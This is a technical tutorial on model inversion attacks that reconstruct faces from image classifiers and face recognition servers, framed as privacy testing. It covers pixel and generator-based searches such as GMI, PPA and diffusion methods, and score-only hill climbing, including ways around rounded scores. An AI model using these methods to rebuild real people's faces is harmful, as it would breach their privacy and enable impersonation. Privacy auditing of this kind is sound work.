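Confident noise is not necessarily meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of it consists of patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

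$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it remains useful after an attacker has applied the most damaging change from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. The shape of a nose is probably robust, because an invisible change cannot alter it much. A faint texture spread over the whole image may be just as predictive, but a slight change can erase or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards predictive features whether or not people can see them.

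To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday categories. They perturbed each photograph until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly selected category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, all photographs of a given category received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on their visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. The invisible perturbations must have carried information that applied to real photographs.

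A noisy reconstruction may likewise contain real information about a person's class without showing anyone what the person looks like. But researchers disagree about what these features are:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features, since a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone.
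- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial inputs don't use predictive features at all, and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Looking at the noise won't tell a tester which of these explanations applies.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2019

If non-robust features mislead the search, a model that relies on them less should be easier to invert. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Robust or Private?* with adversarial training, which perturbs the training images to fool the current model and then trains it to classify them correctly. They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary VGG16 network, an ordinary residual network, and an adversarially trained residual network of the same design. The perturbations could change a pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness steps.

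The simplest attack started from a uniform grey image and adjusted it step by step to raise the raw score of the chosen category. The ordinary residual network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, but the result was full of repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns. The adversarially trained network took 1,136 steps, and its images were clearer and usually showed a single animal or object.

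| | Ordinary VGG16 | Ordinary residual network | Adversarially trained residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation images | 82.2% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Steps until the model answered "bird" | not given | 3 | 1,136 |
| Final "bird" score | not given | 150 | 44 |
| Average score on training images | not given | 11 | 7 |
| Average pixel distance to the nearest training image | 132.5 | 97.1 | 82.4 |

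The robust model's bird also scored 21 on the ordinary residual network, well above the average for training images but far below the 150 that the network's own reconstruction reached. The ordinary network responded to a recognisable bird, but a search that only maximises the score would miss it because adversarial patterns score higher.

Mejia and colleagues also tried two attacks that constrain the image. Optimising from coarse to fine resolution improved the results on ordinary models but made little difference on the robust model. The other trained a generator to make realistic images that the target model would assign to the chosen category. Against ordinary models, the generator soon learned to add a little noise that produced the target label, and its images mostly reflected the public data used to train it.

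The experiment is weaker evidence about training photographs than the paper's title suggests. Its classes are categories such as birds and trucks, so a clear image of a bird need not reveal any particular training image. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a specific sample from a trend in the data. They also used each target model's own features to find the nearest training image, which makes the distances hard to compare between models. The robust network trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100 and fitted its training images better (99.7% against 95.7%), so robustness may not be the only cause of the difference.

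A later experiment on faces avoids part of this problem by training in the opposite direction. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained ten classifiers on FaceScrub and randomly gave half of them an extra objective that rewards non-robust features. For this objective, they perturbed one person's photograph until the model classified it as another person, then trained the model to output that label. With the extra objective, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. This supports the same explanation, and robustness also correlates with leakage across several published defences.

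### Why robust models have gradients that trace visible structure

The gradient shows which pixels the score depends on, and adversarial training changes that dependence. Consider a linear model with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a score of $w^\top x$. An attacker who can change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The average margin that remains is

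$$\sum_i \big( w_i \mu_i - \varepsilon |w_i| \big), \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}[\,y\, x_i\,]$$

where $\mu_i$ measures how well pixel $i$ alone indicates the class. If $\mu_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, any weight on that pixel reduces the margin, whatever its sign. Adversarial training therefore tends to remove weight from faint differences and keep it on strong ones.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves a version of this for an artificial dataset. One strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, their average identifies the class more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reverse the answer by shifting each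 of them by 0.08 in the opposite direction. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature alone and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Its gradient is therefore concentrated on that feature, while an ordinary model's gradient is spread over 10,000 features that are each only weakly related to the class. In a face, strong features would include high-contrast edges around the eyes and jaw.

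Photographs show the same difference. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, whereas those of ordinary networks looked like noise. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran generated recognisable images just by maximising a robust classifier's class scores. In 2026, Smith and colleagues plotted gradients for face classifiers during an inversion attack, and those of the adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

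*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients were clearest in models that were fairly robust and still accurate, and that they lost this clarity when training pushed robustness too far. An ordinary model's noisy gradient may also contain useful structure. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) averaged the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, which cancelled some of the noise and improved inversion without retraining any model.

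### Signs that separate the two outcomes

If confidence reaches 99% while the image still looks like its starting point, the search has probably found an adversarial input. A fast rise in confidence is weak evidence on its own, because it depends partly on the step size, and the 2015 attack on softmax regression produced recognisable faces in about six steps. An extreme score is also ambiguous, since the noisy bird scored about 14 times the average training image, but the clear bird also scored about six times its model's average.

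Blurring the reconstruction slightly and scoring it again shows whether the score depends on fine pixel patterns. The tester should also blur some real photographs of the person, since a classifier that relies on fine detail may reject those too. A reconstruction that still scores highly after blurring may show the wrong person. Tang and colleagues used generators to make smooth, realistic Type I examples, and most of them evaded detectors designed for small perturbations.

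A gradient map with visible facial features suggests that the model's gradients can guide an attack's search, but it doesn't show how much the model leaks. Smith and colleagues found clear facial features in the gradients of one defended model, although the standard attack recovered only 10.5% of its targets. Another model had sparse gradients with little facial structure, yet an attack with a different loss and larger steps recovered 87.3%.

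If a second classifier also matches a reconstruction to the target person, the match is not a quirk of one model, but it may still depend on non-robust features, because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones. In one test by Ho and colleagues, a second classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions judged to show the wrong person, but only 0.9% of unrelated photographs paired with random names. Some of that gap may come from partial resemblance, which the unrelated photographs lacked. A second classifier can also fail to recognise a likeness. When Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructions with two classifiers, the ordinary one recognised 43.0% and the adversarially trained one recognised 90.1%.

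The most direct check is to have people compare the reconstruction with several photographs of the target and of similar-looking people. Agreement that the image shows a face isn't enough, because a search that uses a face generator returns a face even when it fails. If people pick out the target, the image is a likeness, but the comparison cannot show whether its details came from the classifier's training photographs or from the generator.

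## Choosing the constraints that shape the image

A classifier's score does not measure whether an image is a plausible photograph, so the tester has to add that information. Researchers call any constraint that does so a prior. Nguyen and colleagues explain priors through probability. The probability that an image $x$ and a name $c$ occur together is $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$, so a search for a likely image of a named person should climb

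$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The classifier's log-confidence supplies the first term. The tester has to supply the second, which measures how likely $x$ is as a photograph, whatever it shows. The constraints below, from weakest to strongest, are increasingly detailed guesses at $p(x)$. A more detailed guess gives a more realistic image, but more of what the image shows then comes from the guess.

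### Constraints on the pixels

Clipping each pixel to its valid range is the weakest constraint. It rules out impossible brightness values but treats every valid image as equally likely, so static is as acceptable as a face. It also tends to leave pixels at the ends of their range. In the four-pixel example, the search on A's logit ended at $(1, 0, 1, 0.5)$. The first and third pixels ended equally bright, although the model gives the first twice the weight.

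A norm penalty discourages extreme values by subtracting an amount that grows with each pixel's distance from mid-grey:

$$s(x) - \lambda \, \|x - 0.5\|_2^2$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the best image in the example is $(0.75, 0.375, 0.625, 0.5)$. Each pixel differs from grey in proportion to its weight, so the image shows the pixels' relative importance, which clipping hid. The image has less contrast, and the confidence in A is only 0.75.

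On larger images, this penalty can favour the wrong solution. In the earlier linear example, an invisible change of 0.01 to each of 10,304 pixels raised the logit about as much as drawing a pair of glasses. The squared norm is about 1 for the invisible change and 50 for the glasses, so the penalty strongly favours the invisible change.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead:

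$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \big)$$

In a row of ten pixels that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 1.8, while a single edge from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only 0.6. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle while keeping outlines. It also flattens real texture, so the tester can't conclude from a reconstruction without wrinkles or freckles that the person has none.

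Blurring has a similar effect without a penalty term. The search applies a clean-up operation $r$ to the image at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \lambda \, \nabla_x s(x_t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size, and $r$ can be any filter, including one that has no usable gradient. Blurring removes fine noise but also softens real edges, and repeated blurring can erase a small scar or mole. Some researchers blur the gradient instead, which makes each change smooth without blurring the existing image again.

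Random transformations target patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. Before each step, the search shifts the image by a few pixels (called jitter), rotates it slightly or rescales it. Over many steps this approximately maximises the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, s(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. The bias depends on the transformations chosen. Random left-right flips, for instance, favour faces that score well both ways round, so the result is poor evidence of which cheek a mole is on.

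Transformations also need less tuning than penalties. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) reports that penalties such as total variation have to be calibrated separately for each network. It replaces these penalties with a fixed set of random transformations, which worked on a wide range of image classifiers. Those classifiers recognised everyday objects, so the settings may not carry over to faces.

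All these constraints act mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a search for "bell pepper" may still scatter several pieces of pepper across the image, and a search for a face could likewise return several eyes. One remedy is to start from an average of real training images, but in a privacy test that would supply part of the answer. Another is to restrict the search to whole faces. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) does this with weighted sums of eigenfaces, the main patterns of variation in a set of faces, but most attacks on classifiers use a neural network instead.

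### Searching inside a generator

The usual choice is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other on public photographs. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, the tester freezes both networks and searches for a latent code whose image the target classifier assigns to the chosen person.

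Feature visualisation used this method first. In 2016 Nguyen and others searched over a generator's 4,096-number code to see what object classifiers responded to. The images had more natural colours and a more coherent layout than those from pixel searches, though they varied little. *The Secret Revealer* applied the idea to face classifiers under the name generative model inversion, or GMI. Its search minimises the sum of an identity loss and a prior loss:

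$$z^* = \arg\min_z \big[ \lambda_i L_{\text{id}}(z) + L_{\text{prior}}(z) \big]$$

$$L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log p_c(G(z)), \qquad L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -D(G(z))$$

The identity loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident, and the prior loss falls as the discriminator rates the image more realistic. The two losses correspond to the two terms of the probability formula, with the discriminator's rating used in place of $\log p(x)$.

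A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the latent code has 512, the search has nearly 300 times fewer variables. The chain rule converts the gradient for the pixels into one for the code:

$$\nabla_z s = J^\top \nabla_x s, \qquad J = \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}$$

Each column of $J$, the generator's Jacobian matrix, describes how the whole image changes when one number in the code rises slightly. Multiplying the pixel gradient by $J^\top$ measures how well each of those 512 changes aligns with the gradient. Backpropagation computes this product directly, so the tester never has to store the matrix's 77 million entries.

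Suppose a generator for the four-pixel images has two latent numbers. The first brightens pixels 1 and 3, the second brightens pixels 2 and 4, and the starting image is 0.5 everywhere. The gradient of A's logit is $(2, -1, 1, 0)$ with respect to the pixels and $(3, -1)$ with respect to the latent numbers. A step of 0.1 times the latent gradient changes the image to $(0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4)$. The fourth pixel darkens even though the classifier doesn't use it, because this generator can't change the second pixel without changing the fourth. In the pixel search, the fourth pixel kept its starting value. A generator can therefore produce a specific, plausible detail that the classifier has no information about.

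### From GMI to Plug and Play Attacks

*The Secret Revealer* tested GMI on classifiers that recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, and trained the generator on other people from the same dataset. An extra training term favoured images that produced distinct features inside the target network. The search then ran for 1,500 steps from each of five random codes, with the identity loss weighted 100 times as heavily as the prior loss, and kept the resulting code with the lowest identity loss.

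The experiment also tested the classifier alone and the generator alone. The figures below are attack accuracies, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the targeted person.

| Target network | Pixel search | Generator without the classifier | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The pixel search produced meaningless patterns that the target network still labelled correctly, while the generator alone produced realistic faces of the wrong people. Neither recovered the right face by itself, so GMI must have relied on information from the target network that the generator made usable. The paper also gives a theorem relating a model's predictive power to its vulnerability.

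KEDMI, the method of *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, makes more use of the target classifier when training the generator. The attacker runs the public photographs through the target and records its confidence scores. The discriminator learns to predict those scores as well as spot fakes, which encourages the generator to preserve features that the target uses. Another loss term favours images that the target classifies confidently, because a classifier is usually confident about its own training photographs.

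KEDMI also searches for a distribution of codes instead of a single code, on the grounds that many different photographs show the same person. For each name it learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and it generates images from

$$z = \mu + \sigma \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The resulting faces vary in pose, expression and hair. However, the attacker has to train a new generator for every target, and a generator trained to raise one classifier's confidence may learn to fool that classifier.

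Plug and Play Attacks, usually shortened to PPA, avoid this retraining. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, used a ready-made StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ portraits. StyleGAN2 first converts $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, in which it is easier to change one feature without altering others, and the attack searches over $w$. It has four main parts:

- **Initial selection.** The attack generates 2,000 random faces, scores each one and its mirror image on the target classifier, and keeps the best 200 for the chosen person.
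- **Poincaré loss.** This replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as confidence rises.
- **Transformations.** At every step the attack crops and resizes the generated portrait to resemble the target's training photographs, then applies a random crop.
- **Final selection.** It scores each finished image under 100 random transformations and keeps the 50 with the highest average confidence.

The Poincaré loss $L$ is the distance between two vectors, $u$ and $v$, in hyperbolic geometry:

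$$\cosh L = 1 + \frac{2d^2}{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance between $u$ and $v$, and $a$ and $b$ are their lengths. The vector $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ has 0.9999 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 93.6%, so the cross-entropy gradient is small. But $u$ is then $(0.625, 0.25, 0.125)$, still far from $v$, so the search keeps changing the face. Struppek and colleagues show a poorly chosen starting face that barely changed under cross-entropy but changed substantially under the Poincaré loss, although both searches ended with high confidence.

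PPA also drops the prior loss. The discriminator rewards resemblance to the public photographs, which can pull the search away from the private ones. When Struppek and colleagues put a discriminator loss back in, the images became slightly more realistic by a standard measure, but fewer matched the target. They tested this and other changes against a ResNeSt-101 classifier trained on FaceScrub:

| Change to the attack | Attack accuracy |
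|---|---|
| None | 93.95% |
| No random cropping | 92.48% |
| No initial selection | 90.25% |
| No final selection | 80.46% |
| Discriminator loss added | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy instead of Poincaré loss | 76.02% |
| BigGAN generator instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.66% |

The change of generator mattered most, although Struppek and colleagues say they could probably have trained the BigGAN better. Final selection accounts for more than 13 points. It uses only the target classifier, so a real attacker could do it too. But the 93.95% covers only the best quarter of the images, so it isn't directly comparable with results from tests that skip this step.

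In a comparison on another FaceScrub classifier, PPA reached 88.46%, GMI 13.11% and KEDMI 5.72%. All the generators were trained on FFHQ, whose portraits look quite different from FaceScrub's. GMI and KEDMI, the older attacks, also used simpler generators, which may explain part of their lower results. VMI, a 2021 attack, is a fairer comparison because it used the same StyleGAN2 as PPA, and it reached 61.63%.

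The advantage of the Poincaré loss may depend on the learning rate. In 2026 Smith and colleagues replaced it with two forms of cross-entropy and raised PPA's initial learning rate tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. With the better form, attack accuracy on an undefended FaceScrub classifier rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. Their main comparison doesn't include the Poincaré loss at the higher rate, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate. But the results show that a tester who runs PPA only with its published settings may underestimate the leak.

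### The part of the gradient that a generator keeps

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), explains why searching through a generator works even when the classifier's gradient looks like noise. The images a generator can produce form a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible images. At any image on that surface, only certain small changes stay on it. For a small step in the code, the image changes by approximately

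$$G(z + \eta \nabla_z s) - G(z) \approx \eta \, J J^\top \nabla_x s$$

This is a combination of the columns of $J$, so it contains only changes that the generator can make. Any part of the pixel gradient orthogonal to every column disappears. The formula also gives extra weight to directions in which a small change to the code alters the image a lot, so the generator affects both which features can change and how fast.

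Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies along the surface. If $P$ is the projection onto the generator's possible changes, their alignment score is

$$\frac{\|P\,\nabla_x s\|}{\|\nabla_x s\|}$$

A score of 1 means the generator can follow the gradient exactly. In the four-pixel example, the gradient $(2, -1, 1, 0)$ projects to $(1.5, -0.5, 1.5, -0.5)$, which gives a score of 0.91. A random direction scores roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$, where the code has $k$ numbers and the image has $d$. For $k = 512$ and $d = 150{,}528$, this baseline is 0.058, so the generator discards more than 99% of a random gradient's squared length.

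Ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly above the random baseline. In a PPA attack on a CelebA classifier, the score stayed low throughout the search while the classifier's confidence rose steadily. Following the small usable component of the gradient over many steps was evidently enough to change the face. Rising confidence therefore doesn't mean the gradient is becoming more informative.

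Peng and colleagues tested whether alignment makes a classifier easier to invert by fine-tuning a FaceNet classifier for 100 people with an extra reward for alignment. They estimated the surface of natural images with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The images were small, and the random baseline in this experiment was about 0.144.

| Classifier | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
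|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Attack accuracy rose and then fell, and it did the same on a second network architecture. Peng and colleagues suggest that too much alignment makes the classifier generalise less well, which leaves less to extract. The rise is under three points and comes from one attack per model, so it supports the hypothesis only modestly. Still, models A and B leaked more despite being less accurate.

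The same analysis led to AlignMI, the gradient-averaging method mentioned in the previous section. At every step, it averages the gradients from 50 altered copies of the current image and passes the result back through the generator. One version makes the copies by adding random noise, and the other by cropping, flipping and slightly rotating the image.

Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the noise version raised PPA's attack accuracy from 81.51% to 83.76%, and the transformation version raised it to 93.76%. A separate face recognition network also placed the transformation version's reconstructions closer to the real photographs, so the gain is less likely to come only from the evaluator's errors. The attack took about 1.6 times as long in this case and up to 3 times as long on other large networks. For small images, running times rose as much as 18-fold, and some combinations with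 KEDMI performed slightly worse. Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to reconstructions that were already poor, because altering them further made their gradients less informative. In one test of the noise version, 20 copies worked as well as 150, so testers can probably avoid much of the extra time by using fewer copies.

A generator doesn't guarantee that the search reaches the right person, because it can also generate other people's faces. Zhang and colleagues mapped a classifier's confidence in one person across a slice of a generator's latent space. For an ordinary classifier, confidence was high only in a small region around that person, so increasing it led the search towards them. For some classifiers trained to resist inversion, confidence was also high for other people's faces, and the search stopped at one of those.

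### Adapted generators and diffusion models

Two later attacks, both from 2024, were designed to reconstruct faces that a fixed generator reproduces poorly. PPDG runs an ordinary attack, fine-tunes the generator on the resulting images, and then attacks again. This brings the generator closer to the private photographs if the first reconstructions were good, but it could also reinforce their errors. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its latent code. It can therefore produce images that no latent code alone would give, but the generator constrains those images less.

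Other recent attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. In many of these models, the starting noise serves as the latent code and is as large as the image. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tests a version of DiffMI in which the code and the image each contain 196,608 numbers (3 × 256 × 256). The search therefore has as many variables as a pixel search, and it is constrained by requiring the code to still resemble random noise.

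Following the gradient without a limit breaks this requirement. According to *DiffMI*, the denoising steps then amplify the irregularities into halos and patchy textures, which the target model may still accept as a match. DiffMI therefore starts only from codes that pass a statistical test for randomness and produce a detectable face. In the 2026 test, roughly one candidate code in ten passed these checks. DiffMI also limits how far the search can move each code, in that test to a distance of 35, about 8% of a code's typical length.

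Training a diffusion model specifically for an attack raises a different problem. Many of these networks predict the noise in an image rather than the clean image, so an attacker can't easily add a loss that depends on how the finished picture looks. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) uses a second network that predicts the clean image and applies the extra losses there. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) trains a diffusion model on public faces to draw a face directly from an approximate embedding, so the attacker doesn't have to run a search at attack time.

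Most evidence that diffusion models improve inversion comes from attacks on embeddings. DiffMI, for example, outperformed the best earlier fixed-GAN attack by 4.0% to 9.8%, but its attacker holds the embedding of a particular photograph. An attacker who starts from a class label has much less information about the face. The 2024 diffusion attacks on closed-set classifiers that *DiffMI* lists required training a model for each target and produced images only 64 pixels wide. For testing a closed-set classifier, a StyleGAN search remains the better-documented choice.

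### How much the choice of generator decides

Changing only the generator's training images can make the measured leak almost disappear. Ho and colleagues ran IF-GMI twice against the same FaceScrub classifier, first with a generator trained on FFHQ photographs and then with one trained on MetFaces, which contains faces from artworks. They counted recoveries with the usual evaluation classifier and with a multimodal language model that compares the reconstruction with real photographs. They made similar comparisons on CelebA classifiers using two other attacks, PLG-MI and LOMMA.

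| Attack and target | Generator's training images | Multimodal judge | Usual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 34.46% | 95.85% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 1.56% | 72.50% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.73% | 98.73% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 48.47% | 88.67% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | CelebA | 79.80% | 90.40% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | FFHQ | 44.93% | 77.73% |

The first two rows used the same classifier weights, so the fall from 34.46% to 1.56% can't mean that the classifier held less information about anyone. The judge wrongly matched 4.41% of pairs of real photographs showing different people, which makes 1.56% indistinguishable from no recoveries. Some of the fall may be because the judge is less likely to match a photograph with a painted face than with another photograph. The usual classifier still gave 72.50%, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the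 artwork generator worked fairly well.

The CelebA rows show a smaller version of the same effect with two sets of real photographs. A generator trained on other people from the target's own dataset recovered far more faces than one trained on FFHQ. The first setup is generous to the attacker because it assumes access to photographs with the same framing, lighting and image quality as the private ones.

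In *The Secret Revealer*, reducing the public dataset to a tenth of its size lowered attack accuracy by no more than seven points, while switching to a different face dataset, PubFig83, lowered it by 21 to 30 points. Framing accounts for part of the difference, because much of the second loss disappeared when the attackers rotated the public faces upright and cropped out the background. The baseline figures match those from an experiment in which the attacker also had a photograph of the target with the middle of the face hidden, so the attacker in this comparison probably had one too. The drop could be different for an attacker who starts with only a name.

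A low recovery rate with one generator is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. From the generators a realistic attacker could obtain, the tester should use the one that best matches the private photographs, then repeat the attack with a second. If the results differ widely, the higher rate is more informative about the classifier, provided that people or a reliable judge confirm the likenesses.

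### Separating the model's details from the generator's

Some details of a sharp reconstruction can't come from the classifier. FFHQ portraits show the whole head, clothing and background, whereas FaceScrub and CelebA images mostly show just the face. When Struppek and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on the tighter crops, their FFHQ-trained generator had to supply the rest. Their reconstructions were also 1,024 pixels wide. If a classifier takes images 224 pixels wide, the reconstruction has about 21 times as many pixels as the classifier receives, so skin pores and individual hairs almost certainly come from the generator.

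For features the classifier could have learned, the tester needs a baseline. *The Secret Revealer* measured how often reconstructions had the right attributes with and without guidance from the classifier. The generator alone got the person's sex right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and guidance raised this to 74%. For glasses, guidance raised the figure from 78% to 90%. The result for sex is stronger evidence of a leak, despite the lower final accuracy, because the classifier added 23 points for sex and 12 for glasses.

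The same comparison is harder for a single face. A search can leave much of its first face unchanged, but running it from many starting codes shows which features depend on the start. Features that recur might still be common to everything the generator produces, so the tester should also reconstruct other people with the same settings. If nearly all of those reconstructions have smooth skin and a slight smile, those features are not evidence of what the target looks like.

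A tester can also edit one feature in the latent code and score the image again. If removing a beard barely changes the target's logit or confidence, the classifier's output gives little evidence that the target has a beard, however realistic it looks. If the score drops sharply, the classifier probably responds to the beard or to something that changed with it. Generators often change several features together, as the one in the four-pixel example did, so the tester should check what else changed before attributing the drop to the beard.

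## Testing systems that return only scores or decisions

A tester without the model's weights has to choose each new input based on the system's responses to earlier ones, so queries become the main resource a search uses. Hill climbing, the oldest method, needs only a score. The tester changes the image a little, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats.

### Climbing a match score

Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, rebuilt faces using only match scores from a face recognition server. Given a record number, Adler's program could submit any image and receive a score for how well it matched that record. Vendors of face recognition software maintained at the time that nobody could rebuild a face from a template. Templates were only a few hundred bytes long, recorded features instead of pixels, and used secret formats, but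 Adler's method got around all three obstacles because it never read the template.

The program built its changes from a local collection of other people's faces. Adler aligned these faces, scaled them to 150 by 200 pixels and computed their first 300 eigenfaces, the main patterns of variation among them. The program then scored the local faces against the target's record and started from one of them, normally the best match. At each step it added an eigenface to the current image at six strengths and kept the version with the highest score. The score stopped improving after about 2,500 steps, or roughly 15,000 comparisons.

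In one example, Adler chose a starting face unlike the target's. The score rose from 0.72, which on this software indicates very different people, to 0.94, a very probable match. The eyebrows, nose and mouth changed most. The hair, ears and width of the face hardly changed from the starting image, probably because the template doesn't record them. Averaging the results from four starting faces weakened these traces of the starting faces and gave an image with the target's main features, but also visible artefacts.

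Adler also tested three commercial algorithms, using ten starting faces. Every final image would have passed as the target at a false accept rate of 0.1%, the setting at which a system accepts one stranger in a thousand. This is strong evidence that the images could be used to impersonate someone, but the evidence that people would recognise the target in them is weaker because Adler judged the likeness by eye.

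Encrypting the stored templates doesn't prevent this attack, because the server still makes the comparison and returns the score. Adler gives the example of an agency that is allowed to check its own records against a database of wanted people. The agency could use the scores to rebuild the faces in the database.

### Rounded scores

The BioAPI consortium, which wrote a standard programming interface for biometric software, recommended that systems return only rounded scores. With rounding, a small change to the image usually leaves the reported score the same, so an attacker using hill climbing can't tell whether the change helped.

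Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around the rounding of match scores by first adding noise to the image. Suppose the software rounds down to whole numbers and the true score is 7.6. A change that raises the score by 0.1 has no effect on the reported score, which stays at 7. But if the attacker first adds just enough noise to lower the true score to 6.95, the software reports 6, and the same change raises the reported score to 7. Adler put the noise in one quarter of the image, tested changes in the diagonally opposite quarter, then removed the noise and kept the best change.

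A run took 3,000 steps, 135,000 comparisons and 122 minutes on a PC of the time. Each step used 45 comparisons. Fifteen tested changes to the face, and most of the others were presumably used to find the right amount of noise. Adler tested five faces at three levels of rounding and converted each final score into a confidence, the probability that two images with that score show the same person. In a representative example, the confidence rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with practically no rounding and to 0.978 with the coarsest rounding.

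Even so, a system with a false accept rate of 1% would have rejected the image from the coarsest rounding. Rounding made the attack slower and its results worse, but the scores still revealed a lot. The survey by Gomez-Barrero and Galbally lists a stronger result for this experiment, a success rate above 95% on 110 people at a 1% false match rate. This doesn't fit Adler's account, in which all the reconstructions exceeded 95% confidence at the coarsest rounding.

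### What a gradient costs in queries

A tester who receives precise scores can estimate the gradient instead of guessing at useful changes. They brighten one pixel slightly, darken it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ means that only pixel $i$ changes. An image with $d$ pixels therefore needs $2d$ queries for every step of the search.

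Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that a black-box attack on their 2015 face classifiers would take 50 to 80 days per face. Their images had 10,304 pixels, so each step would need 20,608 queries, two for each pixel. At about 70 milliseconds per query, a step would take 24 minutes. The white-box search had needed 3,096 steps on the multilayer perceptron and 4,729 on the autoencoder. The same numbers of black-box steps would take 52 and 79 days, which agrees with the estimate.

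The score-only attack on softmax regression, the one-layer model, took about a minute on average and produced faces that looked identical to those from exact gradients. Six steps required well over 100,000 queries, so each query must have taken around half a millisecond instead of 70. A test report should give the number of queries as well as the time, because an attack that takes a minute on a local copy could take weeks against a remote service that limits requests.

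The 79-day estimate for the autoencoder assumes a search over pixels, because a score-only attacker can't reach the 1,000 numbers inside the network that the white-box attack adjusted. An attacker with their own network for turning 1,000 numbers into a face would need only 2,000 queries per step. At the same speed and with the same number of steps, the attack would take about eight days.

### Searching fewer numbers

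*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* reduces the search to 1,024 numbers. It describes every face as an average face $\mu$ plus a weighted sum of eigenfaces computed from FFHQ, and searches over the list of weights $c$:

$$x = \mu + E c$$

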